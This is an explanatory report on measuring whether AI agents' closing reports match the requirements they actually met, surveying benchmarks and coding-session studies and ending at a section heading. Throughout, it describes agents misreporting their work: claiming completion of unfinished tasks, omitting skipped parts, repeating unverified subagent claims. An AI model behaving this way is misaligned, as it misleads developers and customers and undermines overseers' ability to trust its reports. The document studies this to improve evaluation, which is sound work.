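# Scoring AI agents' reports of which parts of a task they completed

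## Tasks with many requirements and the claims agents make about them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model plans and carries out a task using tools, such as a file editor, web browser or command line, without waiting for a person to approve each step. *ASTELD* (2026) adds that an agent keeps its state from one interaction to the next, unlike a plain chatbot. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can explain a strategy and an agent can place the trades.

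People usually give agents tasks with several requirements. A shopper might want three items, each under $250, and a developer might want a new feature that handles large files and comes with documentation. An agent can meet some of these requirements and miss others. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that search the web, lists ordinary examples, such as giving three steps when the user wanted five, or choosing a $260 item when the limit was $250. When the agent stops, it usually writes a message about what it has done. That message can be right or wrong regardless of the quality of the work, so it needs its own score.

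### Who relies on the closing report

Coding agents now work for long stretches across many files, and few developers follow each action. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, and later agents that resume the work in a fresh context and depend on notes from an earlier session. Both rely on these reports to know what was done.

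In one reported case, an agent had to merge some changes and deliver them to a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the changes never reached the pull request. The developer noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

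The reader may also be a customer. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a passenger it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. A crash or a refusal would have alerted somebody, but here the passenger leaves thinking the matter is settled. Advani calls this false success, and distinguishes it from honest failure, where the agent acknowledges that it could not do what the customer wanted. Sometimes no person reads the report. In AppWorld, one of the two benchmarks Advani studied, agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so any software that reads the field gets only that one word.

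When a user caught a false claim in Yang and colleagues' cases, correcting it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time (the medians were three turns and under six minutes). These figures leave out false claims that no user challenged. There are probably many of these, since in *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 233 of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

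### A task with ten requirements

Suppose a developer has a small web application for recording expenses and asks an agent to add a way to export them to a CSV file, a plain-text format that spreadsheet programs can open. The request can be broken into ten conditions. The right-hand column shows what a careful tester finds after the agent has stopped.

| | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The expenses page has an "Export" button. | met |
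| R2 | Pressing the button downloads a CSV file. | met |
| R3 | The file has headed columns for date, amount, category and description. | met |
| R4 | Every date in the file follows the pattern year-month-day. | met |
| R5 | The amounts in the file add up to the total on the page. | met |
| R6 | If the user has filtered the page to one month, the file covers only that month. | met |
| R7 | A visitor who has not logged in cannot download anything. | met |
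| R8 | An export of 50,000 expenses finishes within 30 seconds. | not met |
| R9 | A description that contains a comma or a line break stays in one cell. | not met |
| R10 | The user guide has a page on exporting. | not met |

The agent failed the three requirements in different ways. For R8, it tested the export only on a dozen sample expenses, but exporting 50,000 takes two minutes. For R9, it wrote code to handle awkward descriptions and tested it successfully with a comma, but a line break still splits an entry across two rows. For R10, it never opened the user guide.

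A requirement is one condition of a task that somebody can judge met or not met on its own. The outcome record is the list of verdicts in the right-hand column. Whoever compiles it has to check the work without relying on what the agent says, in this case by using the application, timing a large export and looking in the guide. With 1 for met and 0 for not met, the record is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The report is whatever the agent states about its own work, such as a single "done", a checklist, a set of probabilities or a few paragraphs of prose.

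Task credit is the score for the work. The simplest version is the share of requirements met, which here is seven out of ten. Tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that supplied most of Advani's data, uses a harsher rule, under which a run earns 1 if the final state of the system matches the specification and 0 otherwise. Under a rule like that, the export feature earns nothing. The report score measures how well the report matches the outcome record, whatever the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues propose a test of whether a scoring scheme keeps the two scores independent, which involves attaching three different reports to the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully, and one so cautious that it denies things the agent did achieve. Task credit should be the same for all three, and the report score should differ.

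### Four ways a claim can meet the facts

For any one requirement, the verdict can go two ways and so can the claim.

| | Agent claims the requirement is met | Agent claims the requirement is unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Met** | Accurate claim: "The button downloads a CSV file" (R2) | Underclaim: "The month filter doesn't work yet" (R6) |
| **Not met** | Overclaim: "The user guide now covers exporting" (R10) | Accurate admission: "I haven't written the guide page" (R10) |

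An overclaim is a report that a requirement or a whole task is complete when it is not, and an underclaim is a report that it is unmet when it is met. Task credit depends only on the row. The report score depends on whether the claim and the verdict agree, as they do in the top-left and bottom-right cells. An agent that satisfies none of the ten requirements and says so has a task credit of zero and a faultless report. An agent that satisfies all ten but tells the developer that the last three still need work earns full task credit, but its report contains three underclaims that could lead the developer to redo finished work.

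Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. In 21 reports the builder admitted partial completion or failure, and none of these reports conflicted with the records, so poor work with an accurate report is not unusual. Yang and colleagues give a small example of sound work with an inaccurate report. An agent correctly created four new to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when it had risen to 10.

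The table does not cover requirements that the agent's report leaves out. Suppose the agent closes with "I've added an Export button that downloads your expenses as a CSV file and respects the month filter." Every word of that is true, but a developer who had asked for ten things would still believe that the feature was finished. This is an omission, a report that does not mention a gap in the work but does not explicitly deny it either. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files and sorted the runs that had skipped some files by whether the agent claimed a full review, left the gap undisclosed or admitted it. They counted the first two together as misleading, which seems right for a reader deciding whether to rely on the work. For scoring, though, it helps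 to keep omissions separate, because a check that only looks for false sentences will miss them all.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based mostly on work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes closing messages with long lists of everything the AI did, sometimes with checkmarks, and little or nothing about the parts it skipped. Some messages include a section on limitations, but a reader cannot tell from it that the AI simply left out part of the task. The essay reflects one practitioner's experience with unusually large and hard-to-check tasks, so it is better evidence of what such reports look like than of how common they are.

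Under these definitions, an overclaim is a mismatch between a claim and a verdict, and it can come from an honest mistake. Researchers differ on what the claim must contradict. Smyth and colleagues count an overclaim only where evidence in the agent's own context contradicts the claim, whether or not the work is correct. Yang and colleagues use "unfaithful" more broadly, to include claims that go beyond what the agent's records establish. The three failures in the export task differ under these standards. If the agent says that all ten requirements are met, it is wrong about R8, R9 and R10 according to the outcome record. Only the claim about R10 plainly contradicts the agent's own history, since the agent never opened the guide. For R9, it had a passing test, but of an easier case. For R8, it had no relevant evidence either way, so a confident claim about large exports would have gone beyond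 its records even if the export had turned out to be fast.

Scoring against the outcome record therefore penalises some claims that seemed reasonable given the information the agent had. I think that is the right default for someone deciding whether to ship the feature, because they care more about whether large exports work than about why the agent was mistaken.

### What "done" asserts

An agent that says "done" about the export task is claiming to have met all ten requirements. With two possible verdicts for each requirement, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcome records, and "done" is true of exactly one. Yang and colleagues' cases show how easily a sincere-looking "done" can be false. In one, an agent that had to add a dropdown menu for domains changed a form component, got a clean build and reported "All changes are in place". But the same page had separate controls for adding and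 editing entries, and those were still plain text boxes.

The arithmetic is unkind to such claims even when the work is good. Suppose each of ten requirements has a 95% chance of being met, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten are met is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599,

or about 60%. The expected number met is 9.5, so task credit will average 95%, while "done" will be false two times in five. Most of those false reports are near misses. The chance that exactly one requirement fails is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.315, which leaves under 9% for two or more failures. With twenty requirements at the same 95%, "done" is true only about 36% of the time. To make "done" 95% reliable on a ten-part task, each part would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

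The 60% figure assumes that requirements fail independently, but real requirements often don't. If the button in R2 downloads nothing, for example, R3 to R6 fail too. When failures cluster, the chance that everything works goes up. If a single fault with a 5% chance makes all ten requirements fail together, "done" is true 95% of the time. The chance falls to 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50% when no two failures ever coincide. The 60% figure lies between these limits, and tasks whose parts share many components should have a higher chance than that.

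"Not done" is a much weaker claim, since it is true of the other 1,023 outcome records. This may partly explain the *AgentSWE* result, in which all nine of the reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion. A single gap anywhere is enough to make a vague admission true, so the result may not mean that agents are reliable whenever they admit to a shortfall. "Not done" also gives the developer little to act on, whereas a report on each requirement would show whether the missing piece is the guide page or the login check.

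### Why training may give no reason to disclose gaps

Agents often have the information they need to write a better report. Redwood Research's essay notes that an AI which has just claimed to be finished will typically admit that it did not complete the full instructions if the user asks. One suspected cause of these false claims is the way developers train the models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines reinforcement learning as a technique that improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more frequent.

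If the grader sees only the closing message, the reward gives an agent no incentive to disclose gaps in its work and may well penalize disclosure. Suppose two attempts at the export task did identical work, but one ends with "done" and the other with an accurate account of R8, R9 and R10. The grader cannot see the gaps, so it will give the first message full marks. The second can at best match that score, and it will score lower if the grader deducts marks for the gaps it discloses.

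It is less certain whether this happened to current models. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found agents claiming completion when work was partial or unverified. It suggests that current rewards may favour completion-oriented answers because honest self-reporting is harder to measure. Redwood Research tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for keeping quiet about it. Smyth and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they did not test, and a rival one, that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. They also cite one case in which a developer, OpenAI, attributed its o3 model's false claims about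 its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

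## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

Several research groups have measured how often agents report unfinished work as finished, and their headline figures run from under 1% to over 80%. Some of that range comes from differences in the agents and tasks. The rest comes from what each group counted as a false report and which runs it included in the denominator, so the figures make sense only with an explanation of how each group calculated them.

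### File reviews in which each file is a requirement

Smyth and colleagues built the test suite OverclaimBench around file reviews. An agent receives a folder and a request to review everything in it, so each file is in effect one requirement, which the agent meets by reading the file. In two of the five scenarios, the agent works with documents, either turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. In the other three, it works with code, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing server configuration files, or deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files in each scenario fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every model tested, so agents did not skip files for lack of room. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and ask it to say how it scoped its review.

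The researchers built the outcome record from the log of the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as read if at least one line found in no other file had reached the agent's context, whether the agent opened the file, found the line in a search, or handed the reading to a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the work). A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files and sorted the incomplete runs into overclaims, omissions and admissions.

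The study tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary, and each ran in its maker's own command-line tool. The other four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

| Result | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
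|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed a file and admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed a file and left the gap unmentioned (omission) | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed a file and claimed a full review (explicit overclaim) | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a report that would mislead the reader by omission or explicit overclaim. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

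Models also misled in different ways. Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned. In its 61 incomplete runs, it admitted the gap 25 times and claimed a full review 36 times. Grok-4.6 misled mostly by omission, with 54 omissions and 8 explicit overclaims in 82 incomplete runs. A scorer that counted only false statements would find that Grok misled its reader in 9.8% of incomplete runs and Opus 5 in 59.0%, which would make Grok look much more honest. Counting omissions as well raises Grok's rate to 75.6% and leaves Opus 5's unchanged.

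Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so a reader can't tell from a claim of full coverage how much the agent left unread.

To test whether this affects review quality, the researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario before any agent ran and recorded which lines an agent would have to read to find each one. Agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that had a gap and didn't mention it missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but they had told readers that the review was incomplete.

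Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others, so the misses come mostly from unread files, not from the false claim itself. The 1.8 ratio also pools five scenarios of unequal difficulty. For example, the proof review had more admissions than the others, and its defects were harder to notice. Still, the comparison shows that the unread files often contained something the user needed to know.

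In a second experiment, six Claude and GPT models repeated the five scenarios under two instructions, one requiring them to use subagents for substantial parts of the review and one prohibiting it, for another 1,200 runs. Requiring subagents raised the share of runs that covered every file. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the Claude models gave misleading reports more often when they had to delegate, and the GPT models did so at or near 100% of the time under both instructions. This may not mean that delegation makes Claude models less honest, because it also changed which runs ended up incomplete. If subagents finish the easier reviews, the remaining ones may be those in which gaps are hardest to notice. A lead agent may also see only its subagents' summaries and repeat their claims, though the experiment does not test this.

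The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and settled on large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. This choice raised the figures, so the 67.9% and 80.4% apply to long, tedious reviews and should not be expected on a three-file task. The lenient standard for reading a file lowers the figures, because it hides a good deal of skimming. The agent read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs, and read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs that count as complete.

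### False claims in real coding sessions

In ordinary use nobody has prepared a list of files to check an agent's report against, so researchers have to find false reports in other ways. Tang and colleagues looked for developers' complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories whose owners had published the logs. A language model searched each session for moments when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed episodes that the quoted conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

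In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success, completion or readiness too early. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. It corresponds to roughly 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. One session can contain several such episodes, so at most 18% of sessions had one.

In about 28% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit condition set by the developer and reported it as satisfied when something was visibly missing. These overclaims concern single requirements, much like an agent saying it wrote a user guide page when it hadn't.

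The dataset includes an episode only if a developer noticed the problem and typed an objection, so it leaves out false claims that a developer fixed without objecting and those that nobody noticed. The unnoticed claims matter most, because a false report does the most harm when people believe it. The sample also leans towards early adopters who were willing to publish their logs. The 22.58% therefore cannot be converted into a rate of false reports per task, and it could suggest a rate that is too high or too low.

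In Tang and colleagues' data, misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so the growing share does not show that agents misreport more often than before. Part of the growth may also reflect a change in how people use agents. Misreporting makes up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in code-editor sessions, and the command-line sessions are concentrated late in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

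Yang and colleagues used a random sample instead of relying on complaints. They drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions that also supplied 5,785 of the sessions in the complaint study, and selected one report from each session that had one. They excluded messages that were not reports on work and a few they could not classify, which left 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the records of what the agent had done up to that point, and another verified the judgments. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was unfaithful. Of these, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

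A typical report makes several claims, so the rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues tried an automated checker, FaithDetector, on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports. Its published error rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. A developer who relies on a whole report is therefore considerably more likely to encounter an unfaithful claim than one who reads a single sentence from it.

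The 37.24% figure covers more than false "done" messages, because Yang and colleagues also count wrong numbers and mistaken explanations of why a bug occurred as "unfaithful". On the other hand, claims with missing evidence stayed unresolved and did not count against the report. The sample is also of little use for comparing models, because Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, as Tang and colleagues note.

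Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims to break down what agents get wrong. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raises a service's default limit to 20,000 results and tells the user to refresh and see them all, but the page still asks for 100. |
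| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent sees that a code checker examined 236 files and reports "All clean", though that line does not rule out errors. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent presents one audio component as the proven cause of silence when its tests had not isolated it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reports that a fix is live and healthy, but the health check applied to the previous version. |

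The largest category has three subtypes, all illustrated by the export task from the previous section. In 110 claims, the agent said that everything was complete when an identifiable part was missing, as with the unwritten guide page (R10). In 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had said it would handle, as with the line break that splits a description across two rows (R9). In the remaining 56, the agent treated a real intermediate result as proof of something further, as an agent might if it exported a dozen sample expenses and inferred that an export of 50,000 would finish in time (R8). In one of the real cases, a plugin had frozen at startup. The agent tested it against a simulated client, where it loaded in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would not hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

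These 339 claims are a narrower sample than the 435 reports. The researchers started with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' self-reporting annotations and kept only cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. Because one study reuses the other's annotations, the two are not independent evidence. The taxonomy also includes only errors that users caught, and users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong file count. Multiplying 37% by 69% would not give a sound estimate of how many reports overstate success, because the two percentages describe different populations.

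After a challenged claim, there were 4.3 further user turns on average, but in a tenth of cases the follow-up took nine turns or more, or over 32 minutes of recorded agent time. Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of user messages in the sessions with challenged claims as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Without the initial objections, the figure was still 30.71%.

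Companies that operate these agents see far more traffic than outside researchers do. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety documentation published with a model) for its Claude 5 models. They also report that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them, which fits the delegation results. According to the same paper, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its GPT-5.6 card, and METR, which evaluates frontier models, says models "overclaim". Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from any of these documents, so the citations show that developers look for the behaviour but not how often they find it.

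### Customer service and everyday apps

A third approach uses benchmarks that automatically check the final result, so the researcher can find every failed run and see what the agent said about it. Advani did this with 9,876 customer-service conversations from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, which cover eight model families. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted these failures by matching word patterns in the closing message. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "successfully" marked a false success, while phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer marked an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes (35.6% of failures) and 753 honest failures. The other 361 matched both sets of patterns or neither. If all of those were false successes, the rate would rise to about 56%.

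Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and found 91.5% correct. The labels can still be wrong for tasks with several requirements, because tau2-bench scores each task all or nothing, while the word patterns detect a claim to have completed any part of it. An agent that issued a refund, truthfully said so and forgot to update the customer's address could therefore be labeled a false success, although its error was an omission.

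The share of failures that models reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model, writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Advani found that when it falsely reported success, it tended to reason that the action must have worked, without checking.

The differences between domains are even larger. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently of the agent. These figures do not establish that agents report more accurately when someone else can check, because the 3% rests on just 15 cases in a single domain and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways. Advani reports the pattern without claiming a cause.

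The rate was much higher in AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated shopping, music and payment apps. Of 1,879 failed runs that ended with a "success" or "fail" entry, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success". The runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which all predate 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

The figure also depends on which runs Advani left out. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them as uninformative. He also dropped 3,120 runs that stopped without writing anything. Both choices are reasonable for studying agents that assess themselves, but they mean that 75.8% is not the share of all failed AppWorld runs that ended in a false claim. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%). On the easiest tasks, agents that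 falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, which suggests they stopped checking too soon.

### Robots and proofs

In two newer benchmarks, the agent must state explicitly whether it succeeded, and the rates are lower. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot. The 25 tasks include stacking blocks, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. The agent sees the scene through cameras, decides when to stop, and then submits a short report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden program checks the simulated scene for success, and the agent never sees the result. The researchers tested nine configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (the software that runs it). Each configuration attempted every task three times, and 184 of the 675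 attempts succeeded.

Across the nine configurations in CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues counted 245 correct claims, 74 overclaims, 2 underclaims and 354 attempts that ended with no claim. Almost all of the missing claims occurred because the attempt ran out of time or tool calls before the agent could submit a report. The omissions in OverclaimBench are different because the agent did write a report but did not mention the gap in its work.

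GPT-6 Astra operated the robot best and also reported its results most accurately among the three strongest configurations, claiming success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failures in one harness and 11 of 41 in another. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 claims, 19 of which were false claims of success.

The lowest rate of false completion reports comes from mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave each of nine models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. An agent finished by reporting the task as solved or unsolved. The grader then copied its proof into a clean workspace and checked it again, so the agent could not pass by tampering with the problem statement. Agents failed in 1,369 of 3,069 runs, but 2,959 of the 2,969 recorded reports agreed with the grader.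 The other ten falsely claimed to have solved the problem. The remaining 100 runs had no recorded report, and 98 of those came from Claude Fable 5.

The benchmark's rules make this more impressive. An agent that reported "unsolved" early was normally told to keep working, while a report of "solved" could end the run at once. Agents could therefore stop early by lying, but almost none did.

### Why the same model reports well in one place and badly in another

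Some models were tested in more than one of these benchmarks, which helps rule out the explanation that Arnal and colleagues simply tested more honest models. For three models, the table shows how many failed or incomplete runs ended in an explicit false claim of success.

| Model | File reviews (OverclaimBench) | Robot tasks (CodeActionBench) | Proofs (AutoformBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 of 61 | 13 of 38 | 0 of 130 |
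| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 59 | 9 of 63 | 1 of 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 of 75 | 1 of 73 | 1 of 189 |

The harnesses and reasoning settings differ. The robot column also understates the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, which ended 54 and 70 of their 75 attempts, respectively, without a claim. Even so, Opus 5 made a false claim in more than half of its incomplete file reviews but in none of its 130 failed proofs.

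This is inference, since none of these researchers tested it. The most obvious difference is that an agent writing a Lean proof can check it decisively by compiling it, because the compiler reports an error if a step is missing. An agent that controls a robot has to judge from camera images whether the mug is on the rack, and an airline agent sees the responses to its own actions but not the final state that the benchmark expects.

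OverclaimBench complicates this explanation. Its agents could have listed the files in the folder and compared the list with those they had opened, but nothing in the work prompted them to. A Lean agent, by contrast, compiles its proof as part of writing it. In a repeated test with two of the models, the agent used the build tool at least once in every run. So it may matter most whether a check comes up in the normal course of the work, since agents often don't audit themselves unprompted.

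AutoformBench could also have fewer false claims partly because about two-thirds of its tasks contain only one proof to complete. On a task with ten requirements, an agent can miss just one and wrongly report the task as done. The form of the report seems less important, because AppWorld and CodeActionBench also ask for an explicit success or failure and have more false claims.

Arnal and colleagues nearly tested the main explanation. On a panel of 72 problems, they took away both tools that let the agent run Lean, and the number solved fell from 36 or more to 1 for one model and 4 for the other. They do not say how accurate the agents' reports were without the tools. If accuracy also collapsed, the decisive check Lean provides would be the likely reason for the accurate reports. If the agents still admitted failure, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps the wording of the instructions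 or how models learn to treat formal proofs.

### Which runs go in the denominator

The same number of false reports can produce a low or a high rate, depending on what it is divided by. The table gives three versions of the rate for the four benchmarks with enough published detail.

| Benchmark and what counts as a false report | Share of all runs | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of success claims that are false |
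|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench, overclaims and omissions | 54.6% | 80.4% | not available |
| tau2-bench, false successes | 6.2% | 35.6% | about 7% |
| CodeActionBench, overclaims | 11.0% | 15.1% | 30.0% |
| AutoformBench, false "solved" reports | 0.3% | 0.7% | about 0.6% |

False claims are more common in CodeActionBench than in tau2-bench as a share of all runs, but less than half as common as a share of failed runs. This is because agents failed 73% of the robot attempts in CodeActionBench and only 18% of the customer-service conversations in tau2-bench, so the robot agents had many more opportunities to make a false claim.

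Each column answers a different question. The share of all runs is the one for a company that wants to know how many of its customers will receive a false message. The share of failed runs describes how the agent behaves when there is something to admit, and is the fairest basis for comparing agents of different ability. A developer who has just read "done" needs the third column. Suppose an agent fails a fraction f of its tasks, reports success in a fraction q of those failures, and always reports success when it has succeeded. Then the chance that a given "done" is false is

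fq / (1 − f + fq).

For tau2-bench, f is about 0.175 and q about 0.356, which gives the 7% in the table. If the same agent failed half of its tasks on harder work, with q unchanged, the chance that a "done" message is false would be 0.178 / 0.678, or about 26%. If the agent becomes more capable, its "done" messages will be more trustworthy even if it is no more likely to report a failure.

The overclaiming rate also depends on whether it includes failures for which the agent made no claim. In CodeActionBench, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without a claim. The 74 overclaims are 15.1% of all failures but 50.7% of the 146 failures with a claim. An individual model's rate can differ greatly between the two calculations. Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 1 of its 73 failed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 3 of its 20, so a ranking by share of all failures would place Sonnet 5 far ahead. But Sonnet 5 made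 a claim in only 5 of its 75 attempts, while Astra did in 72.

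## Breaking a task into requirements that can be checked

To measure how often an agent's reports are false, someone has to record which parts of the task it completed. This is fairly easy for file reviews and Lean proofs, because the folder already lists the files and the compiler checks whether a proof is complete. In the more typical case of the export request, the developer writes a few sentences, and someone has to split them into separate conditions and find out which ones hold. If the list of conditions is vague or lopsided, the report score will be too, whatever the formula.

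### From a request to a frozen list

Compiling the record takes five steps.

1. Extract the requirements. The person writing the list goes through the request and notes each thing it asks for. If the developer wrote "let people export the expenses they're looking at", that sentence yields the button (R1), the download (R2) and the month filter (R6).
2. Make each requirement decidable on its own. "Exports should be fast" leaves room for argument, while "an export of 50,000 expenses finishes within 30 seconds" (R8) does not.
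3. Freeze the list before anyone looks at the agent's work. A person who has already seen the result may drop a condition that the agent missed for an understandable reason, or add one because this agent happened to break it.
4. Attach a check to each requirement. A script can test the date format (R4) and time a large export (R8), but someone has to read the user guide (R10).
5. Run the checks on the final state, which here means the application and its files as the agent left them.

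The second step is harder than it looks, because a condition can be missing or too strict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has one language model draft the conditions and another check them for both problems. The second model looks for a case where every condition holds but the task has failed, which shows that a condition is missing. It also looks for a case where the task has succeeded but a condition fails, which shows that the condition is too strict. The export list is missing a condition. A file with a single row for the grand total would pass R3, R4 and R5, so a careful author would add that each expense has its own row. A condition that the file must be called "expenses.csv" would be too strict, because the developer never asked for a name.

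In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write checklists for the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether written procedures ("skills") help agents. The model received each task's instructions and the code of its official verifier, the program that decides whether a run passes, but no runs, results or reference solution. For each item, it had to copy a passage word for word from the instructions and choose whether to check the item with an existing test in the verifier, a new script that somebody could write, or a judge, meaning a language model that decides whether the requirement was met. A separate script then rejected any item that quoted text missing from the instructions, named a test that did not exist, or merely repeated the test code.

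This produced 713 items, between 4 and 15 per task. Existing tests covered 82.3% of them, a new script could have covered 14.9%, and 2.8% needed a judge. The quotation rule protects well against invented requirements but not against missed ones, since a requirement left off the list has no quotation to check.

### How well the checklist scores held up

Qin and colleagues worked from published logs of finished runs, so they could not carry out the fifth step as described above. Instead, GPT-5.4-mini read each log and marked every item "yes", "no" or "abstain". The model could rely on tool outputs and file contents shown in the log, but not on the agent's own claims. A run's score was the share of "yes" items among those marked "yes" or "no".

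They tested these scores against the official verdicts using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing run, with ties counting as half. Suppose two passing runs score 0.8 and 0.4, and two failing runs score 0.6 and 0.2. The passing run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and scores that ranked every passing run above every failing run would give 1.

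The checklist scores reached 0.689 on 4,455 runs, compared with 0.619 when the same judge model gave each run a single mark out of ten. On runs that both methods had scored, the gap was 0.056 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.118), so the checklist is probably better than a single mark, but this is not established. Using the same five questions for every task reached only 0.613, which suggests that task-specific wording matters more than having several questions.

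Five annotators compared pairs of runs of the same task, using 96 runs from 12 tasks. The checklist agreed with their rankings somewhat more often than the single mark did (73.0% of the time against 61.3%). Annotators agreed only moderately with one another when rating overall progress (0.466 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They agreed perfectly on individual items, but only 12 items had two ratings.

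The judge also did not always follow the evidence. In 218 cases where it had answered "yes", the researchers replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed its answer to "no" or "abstain" in 78.1% of these cases and still answered "yes" in the rest.

A larger problem is that logs are incomplete. In one run, the log supported all nine items on the checklist, but the official verifier rejected the saved file. The human annotators, who also saw only logs, gave passing runs 8.86 out of 10 on average and failing runs 7.88. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bug fixes, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items, and 58 of 74 pairs of successful and unsuccessful runs received identical scores. The checklists seem usable for an outcome record. But most items name an existing test, so anyone who has the final state should run those tests instead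 of asking a model to infer their results from a log.

### Granularity and weights

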